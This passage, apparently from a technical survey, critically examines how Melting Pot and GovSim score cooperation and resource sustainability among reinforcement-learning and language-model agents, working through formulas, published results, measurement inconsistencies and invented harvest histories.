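The first sum measures how well the game has gone for agent i so far, with older steps counting for less because γ is below 1. The second measures how well the current step goes for everyone else, and β sets the weight of the whole term. If the first sum is 2 and the second is 3, their product is 6, which makes the agent more likely to repeat the action that helped the others. If the first sum is instead −2 because the game has gone badly for the agent, the product is −6 and the agent becomes less likely to repeat that action. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with this rule learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move.

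The weight β made a large difference in the orchard. At 0.5, most training runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the agents guarded bushes, zapped others who approached, and harvested with moderate restraint. At 2, most runs produced agents that followed fixed paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush. This last policy had the highest group return, but greedy agents could exploit it, and it did poorly in the Melting Pot scenarios. The agents that guarded bushes earned the score of 1.63.

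A score above 1 means that the focal agents collected more apples per head than the reference agent at the top of the scale. If the random agent averaged 10 apples and the reference agent 60, a score of 1.63 would mean about 92 apples each. The score does not show how many apples the two bots got, whether one focal agent took most of the harvest, or how many bushes survived. Duque and colleagues address the last point with images from test episodes, in which their agents keep more bushes alive for longer than two simpler methods do. The agents' restraint therefore seems to be real, though the evidence for it is these images rather than the score.

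A score of 1 is also not the highest possible. Leibo and colleagues had already found that exploiters do badly on the Open map because they are selfish in a game that requires cooperation, and suggested that exploiters with shared rewards might score higher. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a Melting Pot contest and reported the best of ten trained agents, whereas Agapiou and colleagues averaged their published baselines over three training runs.

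### What the contest winners were good at

Teams in that contest, held in 2023, tried to maximise focal return. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen scenarios, and that eight scored above 1. Commons Harvest was not one of the four substrates, so the results are evidence about the scoring method rather than the apple game.

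Teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background bots with low ones. In Territory: Rooms, players earn rewards from the walls they claim, and a player who is zapped out does not come back. A video of one episode shows two focal agents removing the only bot and then sharing the territory. The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learned behaviour. In this game, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a claiming beam, and they treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider, so they could attack outsiders without harming one another.

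The organisers defined social welfare as the total return of all players, including bots, but ranked teams on the focal agents alone. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several welfare measures would have done more to prevent antisocial strategies. A separate ranking for each substrate would have penalised the top two teams, which did very well on a few substrates and badly on others.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the contest results to estimate what each entry was good at. The organisers had tagged every scenario with the cooperative demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. From the 16 tags, Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and any tag that did not go with lower scores, on the grounds that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained. For each entry, they then fitted a statistical model in which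 the expected score on test block i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right]$$

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise. The ability θⱼ is the entry's estimated chance of meeting that demand, and the model uses the base chance ρ instead when the demand is absent. Because the model multiplies the seven factors, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

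The estimates for an entry from the winning team and one from a lower-ranked team show how the profiles can differ:

| Estimate | Winning team (Team 1, entry 3) | Lower-ranked team (Team 5, entry 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor scenarios | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.80 |

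The small difference in base chance compounds because it enters the product up to seven times. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, these estimates give an expected score of about 0.29 for the winning team's entry and 0.22 for the other. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the order reverses, with about 0.14 for the winning team's entry and 0.19 for the other.

Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances and were stronger in some abilities, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure did not clearly separate the entries. The researchers think the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios where prosocial ability brought no benefit. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, for example, apples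 grow only if someone keeps a river clean, but in one published test the bots do all the cleaning, so focal agents score best by only eating apples.

These profiles are indirect evidence about prosocial behaviour, because the model estimates every ability from focal returns alone, without data on what the agents did. An entry that did well in reciprocity scenarios without reciprocating would still get a high reciprocity estimate. Some demands also appear in only a few scenarios, so their estimates are uncertain, and the model does not separate an ability from skill at a particular game. The researchers restricted their main comparison to entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well.

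## GovSim experiments with language-model agents: survival and harvest measures

GovSim reports the survival of the resource, the size of the harvest and its distribution separately, whereas Melting Pot reduces an episode to the average reward of the agents under test. When Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim with language models available in 2024, most groups emptied the resource in the first month. The scores show that those groups failed but reveal much less about why. One of the measures, over-usage, doesn't match its published formula.

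### One month at the lake

The five fishers are copies of the same language model, each with its own memory of past months. Their instructions explain the lake's capacity, the doubling rule and the price of fish, $1,000 a ton. Each fisher's goal is to optimise income in the long run. The instructions also give an example in which the group catches 30 of 90 tons and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. The instructions do not mention the collapse threshold of 5 tons or that the run ends after 12 months.

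Each month, every agent privately chooses how many tons of fish to catch, from 0 to 100. If the five requests add up to no more than the stock, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the simulation hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until the lake is empty. A mayor then announces each agent's catch, and the agents talk in a group chat, where they can propose limits or complain about one another. Nothing enforces their agreements. Afterwards, the agents note what they want to remember, the remaining fish double, and the next month begins.

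The agents chat only after they harvest, so they make their first choice before they can agree on anything. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason some groups overuse the lake in the first month. If a group empties the lake in that month, its score reflects five separate guesses rather than a broken agreement or a failed negotiation.

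### The formulas

Let h(t) be the stock at the start of month t and rᵢ,ₜ the catch of agent i in that month. There are N = 5 agents, the horizon T is 12 months and the collapse threshold C is 5 units. If x is the group's joint catch, the sustainable harvest limit is

$$f(t) = \max\{x : \min(100,\ 2(h(t)-x)) \geq h(t)\} = \frac{h(t)}{2}$$

For a lake with 60 tons, the limit is 30. Survival time (m) and survival rate (q) are

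$$m = \max\{t \leq T : h(t) > C\} \qquad q = \frac{\text{number of runs with } m = T}{\text{number of runs}}$$

The lowest possible survival time is 1 month, because the lake is always full when the first month begins. A group that takes every fish in month 12 still counts as surviving the full 12 months.

The gain of agent i (Rᵢ) and the group's efficiency (u) are

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} \qquad u = 1 - \frac{\max\left(0,\ T f(0) - \sum_i R_i\right)}{T f(0)}$$

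Here f(0) is the limit for the full lake at the start, so T × f(0) is 12 × 50, or 600 tons. Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of 600 tons, capped at 100%. It can be low because the lake collapsed early or because the agents fished too cautiously. In the fishery, GPT-4o's groups always lasted 12 months, but their efficiency was only 59%.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' gains, as in the commons game. Over-usage (o) is the share of individual harvest decisions above the limit:

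$$o = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \mathbf{1}[r_{i,t} > f(t)]}{N m}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Piatti and colleagues also published a version of the formula that divides by the number of non-zero harvests instead of N × m.

### The 2024 results

The benchmark presents the same mathematical problem in three scenarios. Fishers share a lake, shepherds share a pasture, and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. Piatti and colleagues count 15 models, although their detailed tables list 16, and they ran each model five times per scenario. The following figures for eight models are averages over the three scenarios.

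| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% | 94.4 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8% | 91.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 52.0% | 93.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 30.3% | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 26.2% | 91.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 | 20.3 | 16.9% | 91.2 |
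| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 91.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 57.3 |

GPT-4o did best, and its groups still lost the resource in 7 of 15 runs.

The last two rows show the benchmark's floor. A group that takes all 100 units in the first month survives for one month, gains 20 units per agent and has an efficiency of 100/600, or 16.7%. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and story, every run ended this way. The benchmark therefore can't rank most of the weaker models by survival or efficiency. Five agents that each ask for 20 units get the same survival time and efficiency as five that each ask for all 100.

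Equality varies at the floor, but it is often close to 90, as in Claude-3 Haiku's case. The random allocation can produce such a score by itself. If all five agents ask for the whole lake, every agent has the same chance of getting each ton, so they end up with roughly 20 tons each and the expected equality is about 90. High equality in these runs therefore need not mean that the agents wanted a fair division. They may not even have requested similar amounts, provided that each asked for more than the random allocation could give it.

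Results also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-4-turbo's groups survived every fishery run but lost the pasture after two months in all five runs. Claude-3 Opus's groups sustained the pasture in four of five runs but ruined the river in the first month of every run. All three scenarios use the same regrowth rules, so a model's score in one of them does not measure a general willingness to cooperate.

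### Which limit over-usage applies

As printed, the over-usage formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. If five fishers each take 20 tons from a full lake, they empty it, but over-usage would be zero because none of them exceeds the group's limit of 50 tons. When all five fish, the score could never exceed 20%, or one decision in five, because only one agent can take more than half of the stock in any month.

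The published scores don't follow this rule. Curvo and colleagues report that five GPT-4o-mini agents each gained exactly 20 tons in the only month they survived, and that their over-usage was 100%. The calculation must therefore have used a limit below 20 tons. A limit of 10 tons would fit, which is each agent's equal share of the group's limit when the lake is full.

Piatti and colleagues use this per-person figure elsewhere. Their prompt about the consequences of everyone overusing the river gives a limit of 10 widgets per factory owner, and their reasoning tests require calculating the most that each fisher can catch. So f(t) stands for the group's limit in the efficiency formula and apparently for one person's share in the over-usage measure.

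It is unclear what denominator the 2024 over-usage percentages use. Claude-3 Haiku's groups lasted one month and had an over-usage of 35.71% in every run of all three stories. A group that lasts one month makes only five harvest decisions, which can't produce that percentage, but 5/14 can. In the fishery, Llama-2-70B's agents always took 20 tons each, so their over-usage should be 100% if measured against the per-person limit. Their reported average was 59.72%, which matches the average of two runs at 5/9 and three at 5/8.

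The calculation therefore seems to have counted other records besides the five harvest decisions. These may have been group chat entries, since the number of messages varies from run to run. Whatever they were, they lowered the percentages by different amounts for different models. The figures from Curvo and colleagues don't show this problem.

Among later studies, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reprints the formula unchanged. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, compares each catch with f(t)/N to identify which agents take more than an equal share when one of them has more power than the others. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, instead reports overshoot by the whole group.

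Over-usage measured per person can differ from over-usage measured for the group. If one fisher takes 14 tons from a full lake and the other four take 8 each, the total is 46 and the lake recovers completely. The group has not overshot, but one decision in five exceeds an equal share of the sustainable harvest. If all five take 11 tons each, per-person over-usage is 100% even though the lake starts the next month at 90 tons, because the percentage counts how many decisions exceed the limit, not by how much.

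### A greedy newcomer

In a second experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four agents manage the resource for three months before a fifth joined them. In the fishing version, they told each of the original four that it cared about its village and the people there, and told the newcomer that it just wanted to make money, didn't care whether any fish remained, and was willing to break the rules.

Averaged over the three stories, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a drop of three runs out of 15, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. All five fishery groups still lasted the full 12 months, but every pasture and river group collapsed. In an example conversation from the fishery, the newcomer has taken 40 of the 80 tons caught. The others object, and it replies that it is open to a more balanced strategy.

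Equality is lower partly because of the greedy instructions and partly because the newcomer missed three months. Even if it took the same 10 tons a month as everyone else, it would finish with 90 tons against the others' 120, and equality would be about 0.96. Most of the average drop came from the river, where the score fell from 90.5 to 42.7. In the fishery, it fell from 98.0 to 85.8.

The average gains reported for the river and pasture stories, 12.0 and 11.5 units per agent, must leave out part of the harvest. Every run in these stories collapsed, and to push a full resource below 5 units, a group must harvest more than 95, or more than 19 per agent. If the equality scores come from the same incomplete totals, the size of the drop in equality is uncertain.

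For the fishery, Piatti and colleagues compare the newcomer runs with a gain of 108.8 tons per agent in ordinary runs, but that figure is for GPT-4-turbo, and the figure for GPT-4o is 71.4. If GPT-4o played the newcomer runs, as the comparisons in the other two scenarios suggest, then the average gain rose from 71.4 to 81.0 tons when the greedy agent joined. That would be plausible, because GPT-4o's groups had been leaving much of the sustainable catch in the lake. A greedy agent could take some of this surplus, which would raise efficiency but make the division less equal.

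### Taking away the conversation

To test whether talking helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. They report that over-usage rose by 22%, meaning percentage points. The simple average over the four models and three stories rose from about 24% to 45%. The table shows seven of the 12 model-story combinations.

| Model and story | Survival with talk (months) | Survival without talk (months) | Over-usage with talk | Over-usage without talk |
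|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fishery | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o, pasture | 6.6 | 4.0 | 24.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, river | 9.2 | 2.4 | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Claude-3 Opus, fishery | 9.6 | 10.5 | 18.8% | 38.9% |
| Claude-3 Opus, pasture | 10.2 | 2.3 | 9.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo, pasture | 2.0 | 2.8 | 35.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-110B, fishery | 6.6 | 10.2 | 28.5% | 25.7% |

Without communication, over-usage rose on average, but the effect on survival was less consistent. Groups that could not communicate survived for less time in five of the 12 combinations, for longer in five, and for the full 12 months either way in two. On average, they survived about one month less, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Efficiency fell by four points, which was also not significant (p = 0.398). Equality fell significantly, by about four points.

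The problem with the denominator may have exaggerated the rise in over-usage. In the fishery runs without chat, the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo are consistent with counting only harvest decisions. For GPT-4o, 31.67% is 95 of the 300 decisions in five full runs, and for GPT-4-turbo, 11.33% is 34 of 300. If chat entries inflated the denominator, they did so only in the runs with chat, so removing chat would raise the percentage even if the agents harvested as before.

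This could change how GPT-4-turbo's pasture results should be read. Its groups scored 35.1% with communication, close to the 5/14 (35.7%) scored by Claude-3 Haiku's groups, which used up the resource in one month. A plain count might put the GPT-4-turbo figure close to 100%. The apparent rise to 73.7% without communication would then be a fall, which would also fit the slightly longer survival in those runs.

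In other cases the effect is too large for the denominator to explain. Even if GPT-4o's 0.4% in the fishery were three times as high, it would be far below 31.7%. In the pasture and on the river, GPT-4o's groups also lost the resource much sooner when they couldn't talk. Conversation clearly helped GPT-4o, but the 22-point average is a poor guide to how much it helped the four models in general.

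In most conversations, the agents agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit, which suggests how talk can help. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to label each utterance. It classified 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as relational talk, which covers excuses and punishment. When a researcher labelled 100 utterances by hand using the finer subcategories, the labels matched GPT-4-turbo's 72% of the time.

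A group can also agree on a limit that is too low. In one conversation, the fishers have just caught 49 tons, one ton below the limit for a full lake, and an agent proposes a joint cap of 40. If the group kept to that cap for 12 months, it would catch 480 tons, an efficiency of 80% despite perfect cooperation.

### Reasoning tests and survival

Because some models failed so quickly, Piatti and colleagues separately tested the models' understanding of the game. They posed four kinds of question, with 150 problems of each kind using varying numbers, and checked how closely each model's accuracy tracked its average survival time. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in survival time between models that a straight-line fit to accuracy accounts for. The last two columns give accuracy on the fishery questions.

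| Question | R² with survival time | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many fish will there be next month if everyone catches a given amount? | 0.69 | 74% | 16% |
| How many tons would you catch this month? | 0.92 | 53% | 4% |
| If everyone catches the same, what is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 | 97% | 100% |
| What is the most each can take, with nothing said about the others? | 0.82 | 100% | 76% |

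For a lake with 60 tons, the answer to the third question is 6 tons each, since the remaining 30 tons double to 60. For the second question, the researchers accepted any catch from zero up to the sustainable limit, so an agent that refuses to fish passes.

The second question has the strongest correlation, but it is almost the same prompt that agents receive when they harvest in the simulation. A model that answers with too large a catch in the test will probably do the same in its first month, and many models' runs ended in that month. The R² of 0.92 is therefore mostly evidence that the models behave consistently, and it doesn't identify the skill they lack.

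The other three questions come closer to testing understanding, and their correlations with survival are also strong. But these correlations can't show that better reasoning caused the longer survival, because more capable models tend to be better at many things. The wording may also have affected some scores. The river version of the first question asks how polluted the river will be, while the researchers' marking formula gives the amount of clean water. Claude-3 Opus got 11% of the river problems right, compared with 50% of the fishery ones, though GPT-4 got 97% of the river problems right.

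Llama-3-70B's results show that poor arithmetic can't fully explain overfishing. The model calculated the sustainable share correctly every time it was asked to do so assuming equal catches. But when asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of cases, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most of the groups collapsed because the models lacked foresight. Greed alone is a weaker explanation, because an agent that emptied the lake with the others got 20 tons, whereas steady harvesting would have brought it 120. Even a purely selfish agent with some foresight would choose steady harvesting, unless it expected the others to empty the lake first. The tests don't rule out that expectation, and the agents had no chance to reassure one another before the first harvest.

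Two further findings support the researchers' explanation. Agents survived about four months longer on average when the prompt stated the sustainable limit and warned what happens if everyone exceeds it. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) also found in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that later models trained to reason outperform general-purpose models of similar size, and Silverio (2026) reports in *Reproducibility Study* that a small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters can sustain the resource.

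## Calculated examples: the same harvest histories under each measure

The six harvest histories below are invented. Every catch is known, so an odd score must come from the measure and not from the agents. The histories follow the rules of GovSim's fishery, with five fishers, 12 months and a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. The fishers split each month's catch equally in every history except E.

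- A: The group takes 50 tons every month. The other 50 double, so the lake is always full again. The total is 12 × 50 = 600 tons.
- B: The group takes 90 tons in month 1 and 10 tons a month after that. The 10 tons left double to 20, and taking 10 leaves 10 again. The total is 90 + 11 × 10 = 200 tons.
- C: The group takes 50 tons a month for ten months and all 100 tons in month 11. The total is 10 × 50 + 100 = 600 tons.
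- D: The group takes all 100 tons in month 1.
- E: One fisher takes 50 tons every month and the others take nothing. The total is 600 tons.
- F: The group takes 50 tons a month for 11 months and all 100 tons in month 12. The total is 11 × 50 + 100 = 650 tons.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest (tons) | 600 | 200 | 600 | 100 | 600 | 650 |
| Survival time (months) | 12 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
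| Counts as a survival | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | 100% | 33% | 100% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Over-usage, group's limit (as printed) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-usage, one person's share of the limit | 0% | 8% | 9% | 100% | 20% | 8% |
| Mean harvest month, unweighted | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | undefined | 6.5 |
| Mean harvest month, weighted by amount | 6.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
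| Tons left after the last harvest | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A and F have the same survival time, efficiency and equality, although F ends with an empty lake. F's last month counts toward survival time because the lake was full when that month began. Efficiency is capped at 100%, so it doesn't reflect F's extra 50 tons. F's 650 tons is the largest harvest the rules allow, because the lake starts with 100 tons and can regrow at most 50 tons in each of the 11 intervals between harvests. Piatti and colleagues list 120 tons as the maximum gain per fisher in their tables, but each fisher in F gains 130.

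C also ends with an empty lake, one month earlier than F. C counts as a collapse and F does not, although C's fishers catch exactly as much in the year as those in A. B counts as a survival, although its lake never again starts a month with more than 20 tons and its fishers catch a third of what they could have.

The printed over-usage formula detects no over-usage in D. Comparing each catch with one person's share raises D's score to 100%, but it gives B and F identical scores of 5 in 60 decisions, because in both histories all five fishers exceed their share in exactly one month. That month leaves the group with 400 fewer tons over the year in B and 50 more in F.

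E's over-usage depends on the denominator. The fisher who takes everything makes 12 of the 60 decisions, so dividing by all decisions gives 20%. The version of the formula that divides by non-zero harvests gives 100%, because nobody else harvests.

### When a collapse counts

Studies also count the months survived differently. Under GovSim's rule, C survives 11 months. Borah's formula counts a round only if enough remains after the harvest, so C survives 10. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) defines survival time as the first step at which the stock is at or below the threshold. That gives C a survival time of 12 months, the same as a group that never fails under GovSim's rule.

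Borah's rule would expose F by lowering its survival time to 11. But the published results appear to follow GovSim's counting method. In Borah's simulation, four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that maximum, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Together the agents earn one point for every $3 they take and one for every $1 they leave. In one version, a "king" acts last and may take everything that is left. GPT-4o-mini's groups in that version have an average payoff of 42 and an efficiency of 0.162. A group that takes $117 in the first round earns 39 + 3 = 42 points and has an efficiency of 117/720, or 0.1625. These groups therefore collapsed in round 1, for which the formula gives a survival time of 0, but the table lists 1.0.

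Something like F probably occurred in the same study. When all four agents had equal power, Llama-3.3-70B's groups survived all 12 rounds in every run, with an efficiency of 1.000 and a payoff of 920. Taking $60 every round would have earned 20 + 60 = 80 points a round, or 960 in total. Taking $60 for eleven rounds and the whole $120 in the last would have earned 880 + 40 = 920. Other sequences of harvests can also add up to 920, so the match doesn't prove that this happened. If the groups emptied the pool in the last round, they still received perfect scores for survival and efficiency.

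### Rewarding late harvests

Mean harvest time, the gridworld measure called "sustainability", has two versions, and B separates them. Perolat and colleagues average the moments at which an agent receives any reward, then average over agents. In B every fisher catches something every month, so the result is 6.5, the same as for A. If each ton counts equally instead, the 90 tons of month 1 pull the average down:

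$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times (2 + 3 + \dots + 12)}{200} = \frac{860}{200} = 4.3$$

In the apple game, an agent never collects more than one apple per step, so the amounts within one agent's record make no difference. Averaging over agents still affects the result, because an agent with two apples counts as much as one with 200. Eccles and colleagues avoid this by averaging over apples. The original formula also has no value for an agent that never harvests, which leaves E undefined. Skipping the four idle fishers gives an E of 6.5, while entering zeros for them gives 1.3.

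Even when weighted by amount, the measure favors late harvests. F scores 6.9, higher than A, because its fishers take so much in the last month. A group in which each fisher takes only one ton, in month 12, scores 12, the maximum under both versions, with an efficiency of under 1%. A group that waits until month 12 and then empties the lake also scores 12. In a 1,000-step gridworld, an agent that picks its only apple at the last step scores 1,000, twice as much as an agent that picks steadily.

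A low mean harvest time is therefore more informative than a high one. If agents try to harvest throughout the run and the mean is still low, the resource probably ran out. A high mean shows only that the harvest came late, so readers also need the total harvest.

### One name for several calculations

The next table applies three more published formulas to the same histories. For Gupta and colleagues' measure, it uses 50 tons as the best monthly harvest.

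| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Efficiency", Perolat and colleagues (tons per month) | 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 8.3 | 50 | 54.2 |
| "Efficiency", Gupta and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| "Sustainability Index", *Phi-Actor-Critic* | 600 | 200 | 600 | 100 | 120 | 650 |

The first formula has no reference point, so a reader cannot tell whether 50 is good without knowing how fast the lake regrows. Gupta and colleagues divide each round's harvest by the best sustainable harvest, as GovSim does for the whole run, but set no cap. They read a value above 1 as over-harvesting that leads to collapse. This works for single rounds, where emptying the full lake scores 2.0, but averaging across rounds can hide over-harvesting. C averages exactly 1.00 because the lack of a harvest in month 12 offsets the double harvest in month 11. D averages 0.17 if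 all 12 months are counted and 2.0 if only the month before the collapse is counted.

"Efficiency" can rank groups in the opposite order to their earnings. In Borah's game with equal power, GPT-4o's groups have an efficiency of 0.809 and a payoff of 1,052, while GPT-5's groups have an efficiency of 1.000 and a payoff of 925. Money left in the pool pays the group three times as much per round as money taken out. A group that never takes anything would have an efficiency of zero but earn the maximum of 1,440 points.

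Definitions of "sustainability" vary more. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), which presents a training method for groups of agents, multiplies equality by total return and calls the product a Sustainability Index. The formula includes neither time nor stock. F gets the highest value of the six histories, and C gets the same value as A. E, which has a full lake every month, scores 120, only 20 more than the score for emptying the lake at once.

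In the study's Harvest experiment, the new method averages 99.4 on this index and MAPPO, an established method, averages 95.5. The standard deviations over five runs are 2.7 and 7.6, so the ranges overlap. The new method collected more apples (134 against 117), and MAPPO divided them more evenly. The study interprets the new method's high total as a sign that its agents did not strip the orchard early. The index adds no further evidence of this, because its other factor, equality, was high even when Wei and colleagues' agents depleted the orchard.

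"Survival" and "gain" also have more than one meaning. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination among language models, reports survival in GovSim as a percentage of the 12-round horizon. By that measure, C's survival is 92%, although its survival rate is 0%. The study also sums gain over all agents, so A's gain is 600, compared with 120 under the original benchmark's per-agent measure.

### Scores stuck at the top or bottom

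A survival time of 12 months means at least 12 months, because observation ended before the event occurred. Statisticians call such a record censored. *SurvBench* (2025), a tool that prepares hospital records for survival analysis, similarly cuts off intensive-care records at 240 hours by default. Its documentation warns that this increases the share of censored records and changes the distribution of survival times.

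Averaging censored values as if they were exact gives a lower bound on how long the resource would have lasted. It also combines runs that survived to the end with runs that collapsed. GPT-4o's average of 9.3 months in the original benchmark comes from eight runs that reached month 12 and seven that collapsed after about six months on average. Borah reports an average of 8.0 rounds for GPT-4o in a game where the king may also lie about the size of the pool. Three of those five runs lasted 12 rounds, so the other two must have averaged two rounds, and no run lasted close to eight. The 95% interval of ± 4.8 around that average extends to 12.8 rounds, although the game stops at 12.

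A plot of the share of runs still going in each month would show this pattern directly. For GPT-4o's king game, the curve would drop by 40 percentage points in the first few rounds and then stay flat.

Once every run reaches the horizon, survival can't rise any further. When Piatti and colleagues stated the sustainable limit in the fishery prompt, survival for GPT-4o's groups stayed at its maximum, but efficiency rose by 38 points, to 98%. The researchers tested the average effect on survival without two combinations of model and story that were already at the maximum.

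The same ceiling appears in gridworlds. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) measures the time until the apples run out in Harvest. That time falls early in training, as the agents get better at picking, then rises and levels off at 500 steps, the length of an episode. Once it levels off, the measure is the same for an orchard with one productive patch as for a full one.

Scores at a floor or ceiling also have no spread. In the fishery, GPT-4o's survival time is 12.00 ± 0.00 and Claude-3 Haiku's is 1.00 ± 0.00. The zeros mean that five runs gave the same capped value, but a sixth run could still differ.

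### What five or fifteen runs can show

GPT-4o survived 8 of 15 runs in the original benchmark. If the runs were independent and had the same chance of survival, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for that chance would be about 30% to 75%. Claude-3 Opus survived 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo 6, so the order of the top three depends on gaps of a single run. Piatti and colleagues give intervals for survival time, gain, efficiency, equality and over-usage, but not for the survival rate.

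But the runs do not all have the same chance of survival. GPT-4o survived five of five runs in the fishery, one of five in the pasture and two of five on the river. The interval of 30% to 75% is probably somewhat too wide for the average over these three stories alone, because much of the variation lies between the stories. It is too narrow for shared resources in general, because three stories are a very small sample of those a researcher could write. The runs within a story may also be close copies of each other, because the researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time, and they note that only some randomness remained.

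The uncertainty is even larger for a single story. Five survivals in five runs are compatible with a true survival rate of about 57% to 100%, and no survivals in five runs with a rate of 0% to about 43%.

Pairing the runs helps, but five pairs are still few. Rehm tests whether agents that can make laws manage a resource better than agents that cannot, starting both conditions from the same five seeds for each of eight models. The main outcomes are pass or fail, and an exact McNemar test compares the pairs in which only one condition passed. If a model passed all five runs with laws and failed all five without them, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so even the clearest possible result for one model would miss the usual 0.05 level. Combining the eight models gives 40 pairs, enough to detect a large effect.

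### Looking for the conditions that cause collapse

Pass-or-fail scores also cause problems for experiments that vary something, such as the prompt, the number of agents or the regrowth rate, to find out what makes a group fail. For example, a group might try to take the same amount from the lake every month, whatever the stock, and take all that is left if there is too little.

| Group's monthly catch (tons) | Passes | Survival time (months) | Lowest stock left after a harvest (tons) |
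|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | 12 | 70 |
| 40 | yes | 12 | 60 |
| 50 | yes | 12 | 50 |
| 51 | no | 6 | 0 |
| 55 | no | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | no | 3 | 0 |

A group that catches 30 tons and a group that catches 50 both pass, although the second is one ton away from collapsing the lake's stock. A researcher who sees only whether each group passed can only keep trying conditions until one fails. Survival time is useful once groups are failing, because it distinguishes a group that overshoots by one ton from one that overshoots by ten. The lowest stock is useful before then, because it falls steadily as groups get closer to failure.

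Random variation makes the search harder. If one run in ten collapses under some condition, five runs will all survive 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the researcher will usually move on. The lowest stock reached in the surviving runs might have revealed the danger. Rehm's study does report graded measures as secondary outcomes, including the number of completed rounds and the group's overshoot.

### A single weighted score

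One way to handle several measures is to combine them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tells GovSim agents how they feel about one another, or how much they trust or follow one another, and summarises each condition with a score S:

$$S = \tfrac{2}{8}\tilde{m} + \tfrac{2}{8}\tilde{q} + \tfrac{2}{8}\tilde{o} + \tfrac{1}{8}\tilde{R} + \tfrac{1}{8}\tilde{e}$$

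The terms are survival time, survival rate, over-usage, gain per agent and equality. The researchers divide each term by its theoretical maximum and reverse the scale where necessary, so that higher is always better. They give the first three terms double weight because these measure sustainability directly.

The table gives S on a scale of 0 to 100. Each value is calculated as if every run in a condition had produced the same harvest history, with 120 tons as the maximum gain.

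| Limit used for over-usage | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's limit, as printed | 100 | 91.7 | 72.9 | 41.7 | 90.0 | 101.0 |
| One person's share | 100 | 89.6 | 70.6 | 16.7 | 85.0 | 99.0 |

Survival enters the score twice. Compared with A, C loses 2.1 points for one missing month and another 25 because it does not reach the horizon. B therefore finishes far ahead of C despite harvesting only a third as much. Someone who cares most about the lake could defend that order, since B's lake survives and C's does not, but would not put F, whose lake is empty, ahead of B, as the score does.

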